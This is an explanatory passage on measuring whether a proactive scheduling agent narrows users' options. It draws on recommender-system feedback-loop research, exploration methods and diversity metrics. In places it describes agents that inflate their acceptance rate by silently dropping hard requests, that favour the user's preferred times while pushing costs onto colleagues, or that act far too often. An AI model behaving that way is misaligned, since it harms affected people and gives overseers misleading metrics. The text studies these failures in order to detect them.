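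Retention reflects a more considered choice than acceptance does, because people decide whether to keep a product at a calmer moment than they decide whether to tap a button. In the model, though, the user keeps coming back whether her net benefit is 5 or 1, and leaves only when it falls below zero. A team tracking retention would therefore see no change for a long time and then a sudden loss of users. Dissatisfied users may stay even longer with an assistant, because it is already connected to their accounts and runs without being opened, so they count as retained if they do nothing.

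An experiment at Facebook shows how long people can take to react to a change. The blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the company's data scientists on a test in which they sent people only a few notifications. At first people visited Facebook less. The team expected greater satisfaction to lead to more use eventually, so it ran the test for a year. Usage slowly recovered and then rose above its original level. A short A/B test would have led the company to reject the change. Other teams can look for delayed effects by keeping a long-run holdout group of users who do not get a change for months.

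The result comes from a company's description of its own work, and more visits to Facebook do not prove that people were better off, although the data scientists also report higher satisfaction. The increase in visits is still better evidence than a rise in the click rate, because it is measured per person rather than per notification. For example, Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that demotes repetitive notifications. The daily volume fell significantly and the click rate rose, but an assistant can get both results just by dropping its less popular suggestions.

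Instagram had earlier addressed this problem more directly. According to Meta (2022), the company switched from a model of click rates to a model of incremental impact, the difference that sending a notification makes, to decide which notifications to send. It then sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement. This suggests that many of the notifications people clicked had made little difference to how much they used the app.

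### Asking people what they want

If behaviour can mislead, developers can ask users directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two approaches on Twitter (now X). Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would respond to a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes.

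In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

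Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Time spent therefore favoured the algorithm more clearly than participants' ratings did.

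Milli and colleagues also reordered the roughly twenty tweets, putting those each participant said they wanted at the top. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's top ten. What people ask for can therefore be one-sided too. An office worker might tell her scheduling agent to stop reminding her about a difficult client, and regret it when the contract lapses.

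The experiment is limited because it captured each timeline at one moment, its participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and answering the same questions about twenty tweets may have tired them. A later analysis, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests one way the gap between behaviour and preference could grow. Democratic users reply to posts that conflict with their values, the algorithm learns from the replies, and it shows them more such posts. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation causally. A scheduling agent could develop a similar problem if its developers counted every reply as engagement, because a user who kept writing back to correct it would appear highly engaged.

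Even so, developers have good reasons to keep using engagement metrics. One is that every user produces behavioural data, whereas platforms rarely observe stated preferences, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 per cent of surveyed users call their agent's suggestions useful, and the team wants to detect a fall to 75 per cent. By a standard calculation, it needs about 1,100 answers before the fall and another 1,100 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If 2 per cent of invited users answer, the team must send 55,000 invitations each time. Most teams would struggle to run such a survey every month for each kind of suggestion. The people who answer may also be unusually pleased or annoyed.

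Behaviour is also harder to fake on a large scale. A team can word a survey question to attract flattering answers, but it can't so easily get thousands of people to keep using a worthless tool for a year. Behaviour also sometimes reflects how much people value a product. In the two-selves model, longer sessions mean happier users when temptation plays no part and better content holds people's interest for longer.

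The two kinds of evidence can support each other. Facebook's data scientists recommend sending the notifications that a model predicts users would rate five out of five in a survey. A limited number of survey answers can then guide decisions about notifications that nobody has rated. This works only while the predictions stay accurate, so the team has to keep collecting new answers.

Another approach is to ask the user during use, when she has a concrete case in front of her. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that does this for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. A user can tell the extension that she wants more or fewer videos of a given kind. When it cannot determine whether a video fits, it asks her while she is watching. If she watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest adding "video games" to the things she wants to avoid.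 It also shows her summaries of what she has been watching. It changes the feed by inserting and removing videos and by simulating the behaviour of someone with her stated preferences.

In a ten-day field study, fifteen people used either Compass or a version in which they had to take the initiative themselves. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. The other group averaged 0.14 times, or about one refinement across the whole group. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of the feed with Compass and 20.3 per cent without it. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use.

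With so few participants, these percentages could be quite different in another sample. The study also does not separate the effect of reflection from that of the automatic changes to the feed, which people in the comparison group rarely triggered. The difference in refinements is so large, however, that it probably reflects a real tendency to forget settings pages. Barua and colleagues note that ordinary surveys inside a feed are too sparse and too general to reveal what an individual wants. A scheduling agent could ask more specific questions, such as "Your last eight meetings were all before noon. Is that what you want?" The question may itself change what the user does next, so the team should record when the agent asked it.

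### After the user has accepted

An office worker knows more about a proposed meeting a week later than when she tapped "accept", so what she does in the meantime can correct the impression her acceptance gave. In coding, for example, GitHub counts the suggested characters that users accept and keep. A scheduling agent offers several such signals, though each can have causes unrelated to the quality of its suggestions.

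| Signal | What it may reveal | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| She edits the draft before sending it | A detail was wrong | She rewrites everyone's drafts |
| She cancels within minutes | She accepted by mistake or without looking | News arrived just afterwards |
| She moves the meeting later | The slot did not suit her | A colleague fell ill |
| Another attendee declines | The agent misjudged other people's time | That person declines most meetings |
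| She says she regrets it | The result was not what she wanted | The meeting merely went badly |

Comparing these signals with what happens to meetings she books by hand helps to tell the two columns apart. Suppose she accepts 60 meetings from the agent in both January and June, and later moves 6 of the January meetings (10 per cent) and 15 of the June ones (25 per cent). If she moved 10 per cent of her own bookings in both months, the agent's suggestions have probably got worse, or she has become less careful about accepting them. If she also moved 25 per cent of her own bookings in June, her schedule was probably just more chaotic that month.

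The comparison fails if the agent now leaves the hard meetings to her. People move six-person meetings more often than two-person calls, so her own bookings would look worse for a reason unrelated to June, and a decline in the agent's suggestions could go unnoticed. The team should compare meetings of the same kind.

The result also depends on when the team counts. If it counts on 30 June, it will include meetings that she accepted that week for mid-July and has had little time to move, so June would look better than it was. Waiting until each meeting's date has passed avoids this, but the team then gets the measure weeks after the acceptance rate.

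The number of corrections also depends on how much effort it takes to make them. A user may keep a poorly timed meeting rather than write to everyone invited. If the developers add a button that reschedules a meeting in one tap, she will probably move more meetings even though the suggestions are no worse.

Declines by other attendees are the only signal in the table that comes from someone other than the user. An agent could please her by proposing the times she likes best and leaving her colleagues to rearrange their days. Her acceptances and ratings would stay high while more of her colleagues declined. If she is their manager, though, they may come anyway, and declines may not rise.

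Regret is the most direct evidence of a bad outcome, but people often don't express it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of regrettable or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations. They treat their estimate of actual harm as a lower limit because they could detect regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. An agent with access to the calendar can instead pick accepted suggestions at random and ask the user, a week after each meeting, whether they would book it again. Because the choice is random, the sample includes meetings that the user never moved or complained about.

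Even this question will miss some kinds of narrowing. If the agent has stopped offering afternoons, the office worker may leave all her morning meetings where they are and sincerely say she would book each one again. She is comparing each meeting with having no meeting, rather than with an afternoon slot she never saw.

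## How does learning from acceptances narrow what is offered?

A policy trained on acceptances learns only about the suggestions it makes. Once it drops a suggestion, it no longer gets the feedback that might have led it to make that suggestion again. An agent may therefore stop offering afternoon times without ever having had good evidence that the user dislikes them.

Each time the user accepts a morning slot, the policy's score for mornings in similar situations rises, so the scheduling agent proposes more mornings and fewer afternoons. The next batch of responses then contains more about mornings and less about afternoons. Once the agent proposes only mornings, its score for afternoons stops changing. If her circumstances change in March and afternoons suit her better, the agent will propose them again only if she refuses enough mornings to push their score below the old afternoon score.

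Suppose a user accepts 70 per cent of morning slots and 68 per cent of afternoon ones (both figures are invented). If the agent offers the two equally often, its acceptance rate is 69 per cent. If it offers only mornings, the rate rises to 70 per cent, even though half of the options are gone.

Nobody would notice that change in one person's log. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 69 to 70 per cent, you would need about 33,000 suggestions before the change and another 33,000 after it. At 80 suggestions a month, one user would take more than 30 years to receive 33,000. A company with thousands of users could detect the change, but it would look like a small improvement.

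In this example the agent settles on the option she accepts more often, but it can also settle on the other one. Suppose the agent tries one morning and one afternoon, then always offers whichever has the higher acceptance rate so far. This is called a greedy policy. She has a 30 per cent chance of refusing the morning and a 68 per cent chance of accepting the afternoon, so the chance of both is 0.30 × 0.68, or about 20 per cent. If both happen, the acceptance rate for mornings is zero. The rate for afternoons can never fall to zero after one acceptance, so the agent will never offer a morning again.

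The mistake does little harm when the true rates are 70 and 68 per cent. But if she accepted only 40 per cent of afternoons, the same unlucky start would still happen 12 per cent of the time (0.30 × 0.40). The agent would then keep offering afternoon slots, which she usually refuses, and its log would show only one morning offer, which she refused. More trials at the start make this less likely, but they don't help if her needs change later.

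### What happens when the loop keeps running

Researchers have studied this loop mostly in recommender systems, which choose products, songs or videos for people. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses what happens when recommendations also change the user's interests. Its model represents her interest in an item as a number, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. Each time the system shows her the item, her response may move that number up or down.

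Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Their first theorem concerns an item that the system never stops showing. It assumes that above some level, her interest in the item always has a chance of rising further, and that below that level, it always has a chance of falling further. Given this and a technical condition on the randomness, her interest will eventually pass any limit, although it may come back.

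The second theorem also assumes that no single step exceeds some fixed size, and that her interest, on average, rises by at least a fixed amount once it is high enough and falls by at least that amount once it is low enough. Her interest then goes to one extreme or the other and stays there.

A simpler version of the model shows how much depends on the user:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b.

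Here k is how strongly her current interest affects the next change in it, and b is a constant added at each showing. Suppose b = 0 and her interest starts at 1. If k is 0.1, her interest grows to about 2.6 after ten showings and 6.7 after twenty. If k is −0.1, because repetition bores her, it falls to about 0.35 and then 0.12, and approaches zero. The theorems therefore establish what follows if interest reinforces itself, but not whether it does. With meeting times, she might get used to mornings or grow tired of them.

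The same paper also reports a simulation with 100 items, of which the system showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and a failure to click moved it by the same amount the other way. The researchers compared five recommenders:

- one that chose at random
- one that knew her current interests exactly
- one that knew which interests would grow fastest
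- two that learned from clicks and deliberately tried uncertain items, called upper confidence bound (UCB) and Thompson sampling

With every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items. This happened faster with the two recommenders that had perfect knowledge than with the two that had to learn. Making an agent's predictions more accurate therefore doesn't protect against narrowing, and in this model it speeds narrowing up.

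Narrowing can occur even when users' preferences do not change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user chose one item per round and never chose the same item twice, and new items arrived in every round. Users knew their own tastes fairly well, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

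Chaney and colleagues compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true preferences. In one condition, they trained each method once, after 50 rounds, and observed the next 50. In the other, they retrained it in every round after the tenth on all the data so far, including choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. They then paired similar users and measured the overlap between the items that the two users in each pair had chosen.

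When the recommendation methods were trained only once, paired users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. With repeated retraining, all four methods made users more alike than ideal recommendations did, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in benefit to users. Users who benefited less also tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

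This measures similarity between people, so it doesn't directly show that any one person's choices became less varied. But it matters for an agent that learns from many users at once. If most of them accept 10:00, the agent may offer 10:00 to a user whose own best time is 16:00, and if she accepts, that will count as further evidence for 10:00. The retraining result is also a warning for fast training cycles such as Cursor's.

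### Does newer work support this?

Simulations published in 2025 and 2026 support the idea of a narrowing loop, but also show that a team can easily measure it wrongly. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used records of Amazon purchases and found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied, but made purchases across the whole population less varied because demand concentrated on a few popular items.

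The same group revised the first half of that finding a few months later. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. At each choice, a simulated user took a recommendation with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose unaided. The researchers retrained the recommender at regular intervals. At the end, users with higher adoption rates could have more varied consumption than users with lower ones, which matches the earlier result. But when the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, individual consumption became less varied with every recommender in both datasets.

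For a scheduling agent, this means that comparing heavy users with light users in June could make the agent appear to broaden people's choices even as each user's own range shrinks. The team should instead compare each user's range in June with her own range in January. A steady acceptance rate would not rule out this narrowing, because in these simulations variety fell even though users accepted recommendations equally often throughout.

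The simulation may overstate how much the recommender contributed to the decline. When its users chose unaided, 40 per cent of the items they considered were ones they had often chosen before, and another 40 per cent were popular with everybody. Choosing this way could narrow a person's choices even without a recommender. Consistent with this, the adoption rate mainly affected the level of variety and had little effect on its downward trend.

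In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that the language models behind chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them back, and then learn them again, until a population becomes confident of something false. In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity from noisy observations. Each user tells the AI what she believes, and the AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice, and the AI counts it again in the next round.

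Whether the error dies out depends on trust, where 1 means giving another's opinion as much weight as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer when

number of users × AI's trust in users × users' trust in AI > 1.

With 100 users, trust above 0.1 on both sides is enough for lock-in. With a personal agent that learns from one user, the product of the two trust values must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. An agent that treats every tap on "accept" as proof of a preference might meet that condition if its user also assumes that the agent knows her calendar better than she does. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in, and a user has such a source when she attends her meetings.

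They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model discussed four controversial topics with an "authority", another copy that summarised the group's views. The group converged on extreme positions on all four. This is weak evidence about people, because all the participants were copies of the same model.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that offered access to ChatGPT. The analysis covered about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. It measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion, and tested whether variety fell over time and whether its trend turned downward when a new model version replaced the old one.

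On the first question, the main measure gave conflicting results, with variety falling among messages to GPT-4 and rising among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the second question, the trend turned downward at all three version changes with enough data, though some other measures of variety gave unclear results for one of the three. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed downward, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not among them.

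A new version also differs from the old one in ways other than the human data it has learned from. It may be better at some tasks, for example, and people may then use it differently. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why variety dropped and call for randomised experiments. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat's users with those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found differences large enough to warn that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user, although Qiu and colleagues describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias. The lock-in study is best read as a reason to run those experiments. It also concerns the ideas of a whole population, whereas a scheduling agent can narrow one person's options without affecting anyone else's.

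### How users narrow their own requests

A user also learns from the agent. If it mishandles a six-person meeting, she may stop giving it meetings that large, so it has fewer chances to get better at them.

Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, studied this side of the loop at Apple, using records from a smartphone assistant that answers requests. They took one interaction from each of about 14,000 users, and human reviewers judged about 80 per cent of the replies helpful. The researchers then compared users who had received helpful replies with those who had received unhelpful ones, adjusting for differences in device, request and earlier activity.

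An unhelpful reply made people less likely to come back soon. The effect was largest after about 24 hours, at 3.2 percentage points, and was no longer statistically significant after about a week. The study was not randomised, so the result depends on the adjustment having captured everything relevant. The effect of one bad reply is small, but an assistant that fails at the same kind of task every week could cause it repeatedly.

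In a second analysis, Xiu and colleagues followed 5,000 users' requests over six months. They measured each request's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns it a low probability. "Will it rain today" scores low, and a question about barometric pressure scores much higher. In the first month, new users' requests had 30 per cent higher perplexity than existing users', but they gradually became similar as some new users adapted and others left. Those who soon dropped out averaged 10.6, against 7.5 for those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful reply to a high-perplexity request.

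The paper argues from these findings that bad experiences reduce the variety of what people ask for, but it did not measure this directly. Perplexity reflects wording as well as subject, so part of the convergence may be people learning to ask for the same things in simpler words. An office worker loses nothing by learning to write "move Tuesday's call to Thursday" instead of explaining her week, but she does lose something if she stops asking for help with her schedule.

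Both kinds of adaptation make later requests easier for the assistant, so its success rate rises even though its abilities have not improved. The acceptance rate also rises when dissatisfied users leave, and surveys of active users can mislead because they miss the people who left. Xiu and colleagues calculate that a true satisfaction rate of 60 per cent would appear as 68 per cent if dissatisfied users were 30 percentage points less likely to return. After a single reply, they measured a gap of only 3.2 points, for which their formula gives an error of less than one percentage point, so the bias becomes serious only if the effects of bad experiences add up.

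In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. They found that people settled into their own ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions. Phrases from a user's first sessions were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later. People whose early requests were more varied kept using the chatbot for longer, although the study cannot show that variety was the reason. Users began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which suggests that a visible change in the product can lead people to break old habits.

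*Adopt ≠ Adapt* also found that habits persist, and concluded that people may not discover more useful tasks unless something prompts them. This supports Siegler's case for assistants that speak first, but an assistant that has learned to suggest only what its user already accepts no longer prompts them to discover such tasks.

### Exploring on purpose

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes making a suggestion that the policy does not rank highest. In the simplest version, the agent offers its top-ranked option 90 per cent of the time and another option the remaining 10 per cent. If the developers record these probabilities, they can also use the data for counterfactual evaluation.

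Thompson sampling, one of the methods in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, explores more when it has less data. It uses past acceptances and refusals to estimate a range of plausible acceptance rates for each option. Before each suggestion, it draws one rate at random from each range and offers the option with the highest one. After one refused morning and one accepted afternoon, it would still offer a morning one time in six, whereas the greedy policy would never offer one again.

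UCB gives each option a score equal to its acceptance rate so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, the bonus is

√(2 log f(t) / n), where f(t) = 1 + t (log t)²,

t is the number of suggestions so far and n is the number of times the agent has offered this option. Suppose that after 100 suggestions the user has accepted 2 of 5 mornings and 65 of 95 afternoons. Mornings score 0.40 + 1.75 = 2.15 and afternoons 0.68 + 0.40 = 1.09, so the agent offers a morning next, because it has so little evidence about them.

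Both methods explore less as their evidence grows, which suits a user whose preferences stay the same. If her needs may change, the agent should always reserve a small share of suggestions for less favoured options. Exploration also won't stop interests from becoming extreme if they reinforce themselves. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, even random recommendations slowly pushed interests to extremes. Adding a little randomness to the recommender with perfect knowledge of current interests sped this up, because the recommender then found items whose appeal grew more quickly. The paper's other remedy is to keep adding new items. Because a working week has a fixed number of hours, the agent could add only new kinds of help, such as offering to replace a meeting with a written update.

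Exploration sometimes gives the user a worse suggestion. The inputs to the table are all invented. They include 80 suggestions a month, 8 of them for afternoons, and a user who accepts 70 per cent of morning suggestions. The last column shows about how long it takes for the team to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the morning and afternoon acceptance rates.

| Afternoons she would accept | Acceptances lost per month | Time to detect the difference |
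|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.16 | 49 years |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 20% | 4 | 3 weeks |

Exploring a much worse alternative serves the user poorly, but the agent soon learns enough to explore it less. If the two options are nearly equal, the agent will never learn which is better for this user, but the user loses almost nothing if it keeps offering both. A greedy policy would stop offering one of them because of a difference too small to measure.

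Exploration interrupts the user as well as losing some acceptances. In the invented example that introduced the threshold rule, a suggestion with a 10 per cent chance of being wanted would leave the user a quarter of a minute worse off on average, or two and a half minutes if she is concentrating. The agent should therefore explore when an interruption would disturb her little, and only with suggestions she can still refuse. An experimental invitation sent without her approval would impose the experiment on her colleagues.

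Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described the Calendar Apprentice in *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994). It suggested details such as a meeting's time, length and place, which the user could accept or replace. The system learned from whatever she finally entered. If she replaced 10:00 with 15:00, it gained evidence about a time it had not suggested, which a "reject" button alone would not have provided. Its predictions became less accurate when a new semester changed people's routines, so it had to keep learning from recent meetings.

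Later systems offered several schedules at once and learned from which one the user chose. In *Active Preference Learning for Personalized Calendar Scheduling Assistance* (2005), Gervasio, Moffitt and colleagues treated choosing which schedules to offer as a compromise, because the options the system would learn most from may not be the most helpful to the user. In *Entropy-Driven Online Active Learning for Interactive Calendar Management* (2007), Weber and Pollack deliberately selected varied options while trying to keep them acceptable.

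A present-day agent could do the same by showing Tuesday at 10:00 beside Thursday at 15:00. The user spends a few more seconds reading, but she still gets the agent's best guess, and she directly compares a morning with an afternoon. People tend to pick the first option in a list, so the agent should randomize the order. Otherwise it may mistake her tendency to pick the first option for a preference for mornings.

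## How can harmful narrowing be told from good personalisation?

A scheduling agent that mostly offers mornings may have learned what its user likes, or it may have stopped offering her the alternatives. To find out which, the developers need to measure how varied its offers are and compare those offers with the times she chooses when it proposes nothing.

### How varied are the offers?

Suppose the working day has four two-hour bands, starting at 9:00, 11:00, 13:00 and 15:00. The usual measure of variety is entropy. If pᵢ is the share of offers that fall in band i, then

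entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when every offer falls in one band and highest when the offers are spread evenly across the bands. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is the number of equally common options that would have the same entropy.

In this invented example, the agent makes 80 suggestions a month. In January it offers each of the four bands 20 times. Each band contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits and the effective number of options is 4. In June it offers the first band 68 times and each of the others 4 times, so the shares are 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent. The entropy falls to about 0.85 bits and the effective number of options to 1.8. Counting the bands would show no change, because the agent still offers all four.

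Some researchers use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares. Its inverse is also an effective number of options, but it gives rare options less weight. For June it is 1 / 0.73, or about 1.4. Because the two measures can give different results, a team should choose one and keep to it.

Both measures ignore how similar the options are. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) point out that someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often has the same entropy as someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They therefore placed songs in a mathematical space where songs that often share a playlist lie close together, and measured how tightly each person's listening clustered. This score still agreed fairly well with entropy across genres (the correlation was −0.77,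 negative because a high score means narrow taste and high entropy means varied taste). For a handful of time bands, entropy is probably good enough.

The entropy of time slots won't show that the agent has stopped helping with some kinds of task, so the team needs to measure coverage by kind of task. Take the agent whose acceptance rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent after it stopped helping with hard meetings. Suppose that 300 of its 1,000 decision points each month were routine and 700 were hard.

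| Kind of request | Coverage, month 1 | Coverage, month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 200 of 300 (67%) | 250 of 300 (83%) |
| Hard | 400 of 700 (57%) | 0 of 700 (0%) |

To produce this table, the software must record the kind of request even when the agent stays silent.

### Did the user need help when the agent was silent?

The fall to zero would be harmless if the user had never wanted help with hard meetings. The team can check this by auditing a random sample of decision points where the agent stayed silent.

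Suppose reviewers examine 100 of the 750 silences in month 6 and judge that the user needed help in 30 of them. That implies about 225 missed needs, although with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be between 160 and 290. If 225 of the agent's 250 suggestions also addressed a real need, the user needed help about 450 times, and the agent missed about half of those needs.

Suppose that in month 1 the reviewers find 10 missed needs in a sample of 100 of the 400 silences, which implies about 40 in total. Suppose also that 410 of the 600 suggestions addressed a real need, even though she rejected some of the proposed times. She again needed help about 450 times, but the agent missed only 9 per cent of those needs. The miss rate therefore rose from 9 to 50 per cent while the acceptance rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent.

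Researchers use a similar measure to test proactive agents. In *ProEvent*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) asked language models to keep a user's timetable up to date from her chat messages. Their Missed Need Rate is the share of moments requiring a change at which the agent made none. Their False Detection Rate is the share of moments requiring no change at which it made one anyway. Nearly all the models they tested, which were released in 2025, acted too often. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, missed 21.9 per cent of needs but had a false detection rate of 96.5 per cent. Prompting it to consider first whether a response was needed cut that rate to 40.8 per cent. An agent can achieve a low miss rate by acting almost all the time, so a team should report both rates together.

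Li and colleagues generated the chats from a known schedule, so they knew when the agent should have acted. Reviewers of a real agent have to use judgment, and hindsight can make a silence look worse than it was. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reduces this problem in one of its tests by having a model judge each silence only on what the agent had observed by then.

A need also doesn't always justify an interruption. *HALO* (2026), a test set for proactive agents, separates detecting a need from deciding whether help would be acceptable. Reviewers should likewise ask whether the user needed help and whether she would have wanted the agent to speak. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) uses the term "false passivity" for cases such as an agent failing to start a grandmother's morning weather routine despite a valid trigger. The benchmark also includes cases where silence was correct.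 An audit could mix cases where the agent stayed silent with cases where it spoke, without telling reviewers which are which, so that they don't assume every case is a failure.

The user knows best whether she needed help, but asking her takes up her time, and she may not want a stranger to read her email instead. The audit will miss any message the agent never examined, so some of the sample should come directly from her inbox.

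### How far are the offers from her own choices?

The effective number of options in the June offers was 1.8. Whether that is too narrow depends on the user, so the table compares the offers with the unaided choices of three invented users. It lists the share of choices in each band, from earliest to latest.

| Unaided choices (%) | Effective options | Offers that would have to move | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
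|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 10, 5, 5 | 2.0 | 5% | 0.01 |
| 30, 20, 30, 20 | 3.9 | 55% | 0.24 |
| 5, 5, 5, 85 | 1.8 | 80% | 0.62 |

The third column gives the share of offers that the agent would have to move to another band to match the user's own choices. The offers suit the first user well but are too narrow for the second, who uses the whole day. The third user's choices have the same entropy as the offers, but she likes late afternoons and the agent keeps offering early mornings. Comparing only the two entropies would not reveal this mismatch.

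Jensen–Shannon divergence is a common measure of the distance between two sets of shares. It equals the entropy of their band-by-band average minus the mean of their two entropies. It is 0 bits when the sets are identical and 1 bit when no band has a nonzero share in both.

Research on "calibrated" recommendations, which match the mix of a user's interests, more often uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, according to the survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025). If p is the user's share for an option and q is the agent's, the formula is

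Σ p log₂ (p / q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite when the agent never offers something the user chooses, which is the most serious form of narrowing. Researchers avoid this by mixing a small part of the user's own distribution into the agent's. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) gives 0.01 as the usual mixing value, but the result depends heavily on this arbitrary setting. If a user splits her choices equally between mornings and afternoons while the agent offers only mornings, the divergence is 2.8 bits with a mixing value of 0.01 and 4.5 bits with 0.001. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which needs no mixing value, is 0.31 bits in the same case.

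A more serious difficulty is choosing the data used to estimate the user's distribution. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), which concerns home pages that mix music, podcasts and audiobooks, notes that earlier work often used the user's past interactions. For a scheduling agent, these would include every suggestion she has accepted. If she accepted morning slots because the agent offered little else, her history would be mostly mornings and the agent would look well calibrated. The comparison should therefore use only her unaided choices, which the team can collect by randomly withholding some suggestions.

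### Why one baseline is not enough

The agent can also influence the user's unaided choices. After six months of morning meetings, she may book mornings out of habit, and a comparison made in June would then show a good match between her unaided choices and the agent's offers. The team therefore needs a second baseline, drawn from her choices before she had the agent. The table shows how to interpret the two baselines when the agent's current offers are narrow.

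| Choices before the agent | Unaided choices now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow, in the same bands | The agent serves a settled preference |
| Varied | Varied | The agent has narrowed its offers, but she still wants variety |
| Varied | Narrow | The agent has shaped her choices, or her circumstances have changed |
| Narrow | Varied | Her needs have become more varied and the agent has not kept up |

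An earlier baseline is easier to get for a scheduling agent, because the user's old calendar may already contain one. The team should count only meetings whose time the user chose, since a calendar also contains other people's choices. It should also save a dated copy, because products often keep only the current state. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited a news app that kept each user's current profile but no history of edits, so nobody could reconstruct what readers had originally said they wanted.

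The third row is the hardest to interpret. Perhaps the user's child started nursery in March and she can no longer meet after 15:00. If her unaided choices moved to the morning before the agent's offers did, the agent was probably following her. If the offers moved first, the agent is a more likely cause, though not a certain one. The team can also ask her what changed, or check whether appointments the agent never handles, such as dentist visits, moved to the morning too.

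A narrow range may not be best for her even if it matches both baselines. She may never have tried replacing a weekly meeting with a written update, so neither baseline would include that choice. The test shows whether the agent has restricted her, but an agent that only copies her old habits may still miss chances to help.

### People narrow on their own too

A comparison between January and June also assumes that the user's choices would have stayed the same without the agent. *Exploring the filter bubble* casts doubt on this. It is an early study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, and Nguyen (2014) explains its method.

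The researchers discarded each person's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had suggested those films to learn about new users. They also discarded ratings from the next three months, when people might still have been rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. The "following group" had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and the "ignoring group" had never taken any. The researchers measured how similar the films were using tags that described their content.

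The films that MovieLens recommended became more alike over time, and so did the films people rated. But the range of films people rated narrowed less among those who followed recommendations than among those who ignored them. Nguyen suggested in Communications of the ACM that people hesitate to spend two or three hours on an unfamiliar film, and that a confident recommendation makes the risk seem worth taking.

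People chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations, so those who did may simply have been more adventurous. A simulation in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) reproduces the pattern without that difference between users. Its simulated users chose increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations made each user's choices more varied but made different users' choices more alike. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, the consumption of users who never took a recommendation also became less varied over time.

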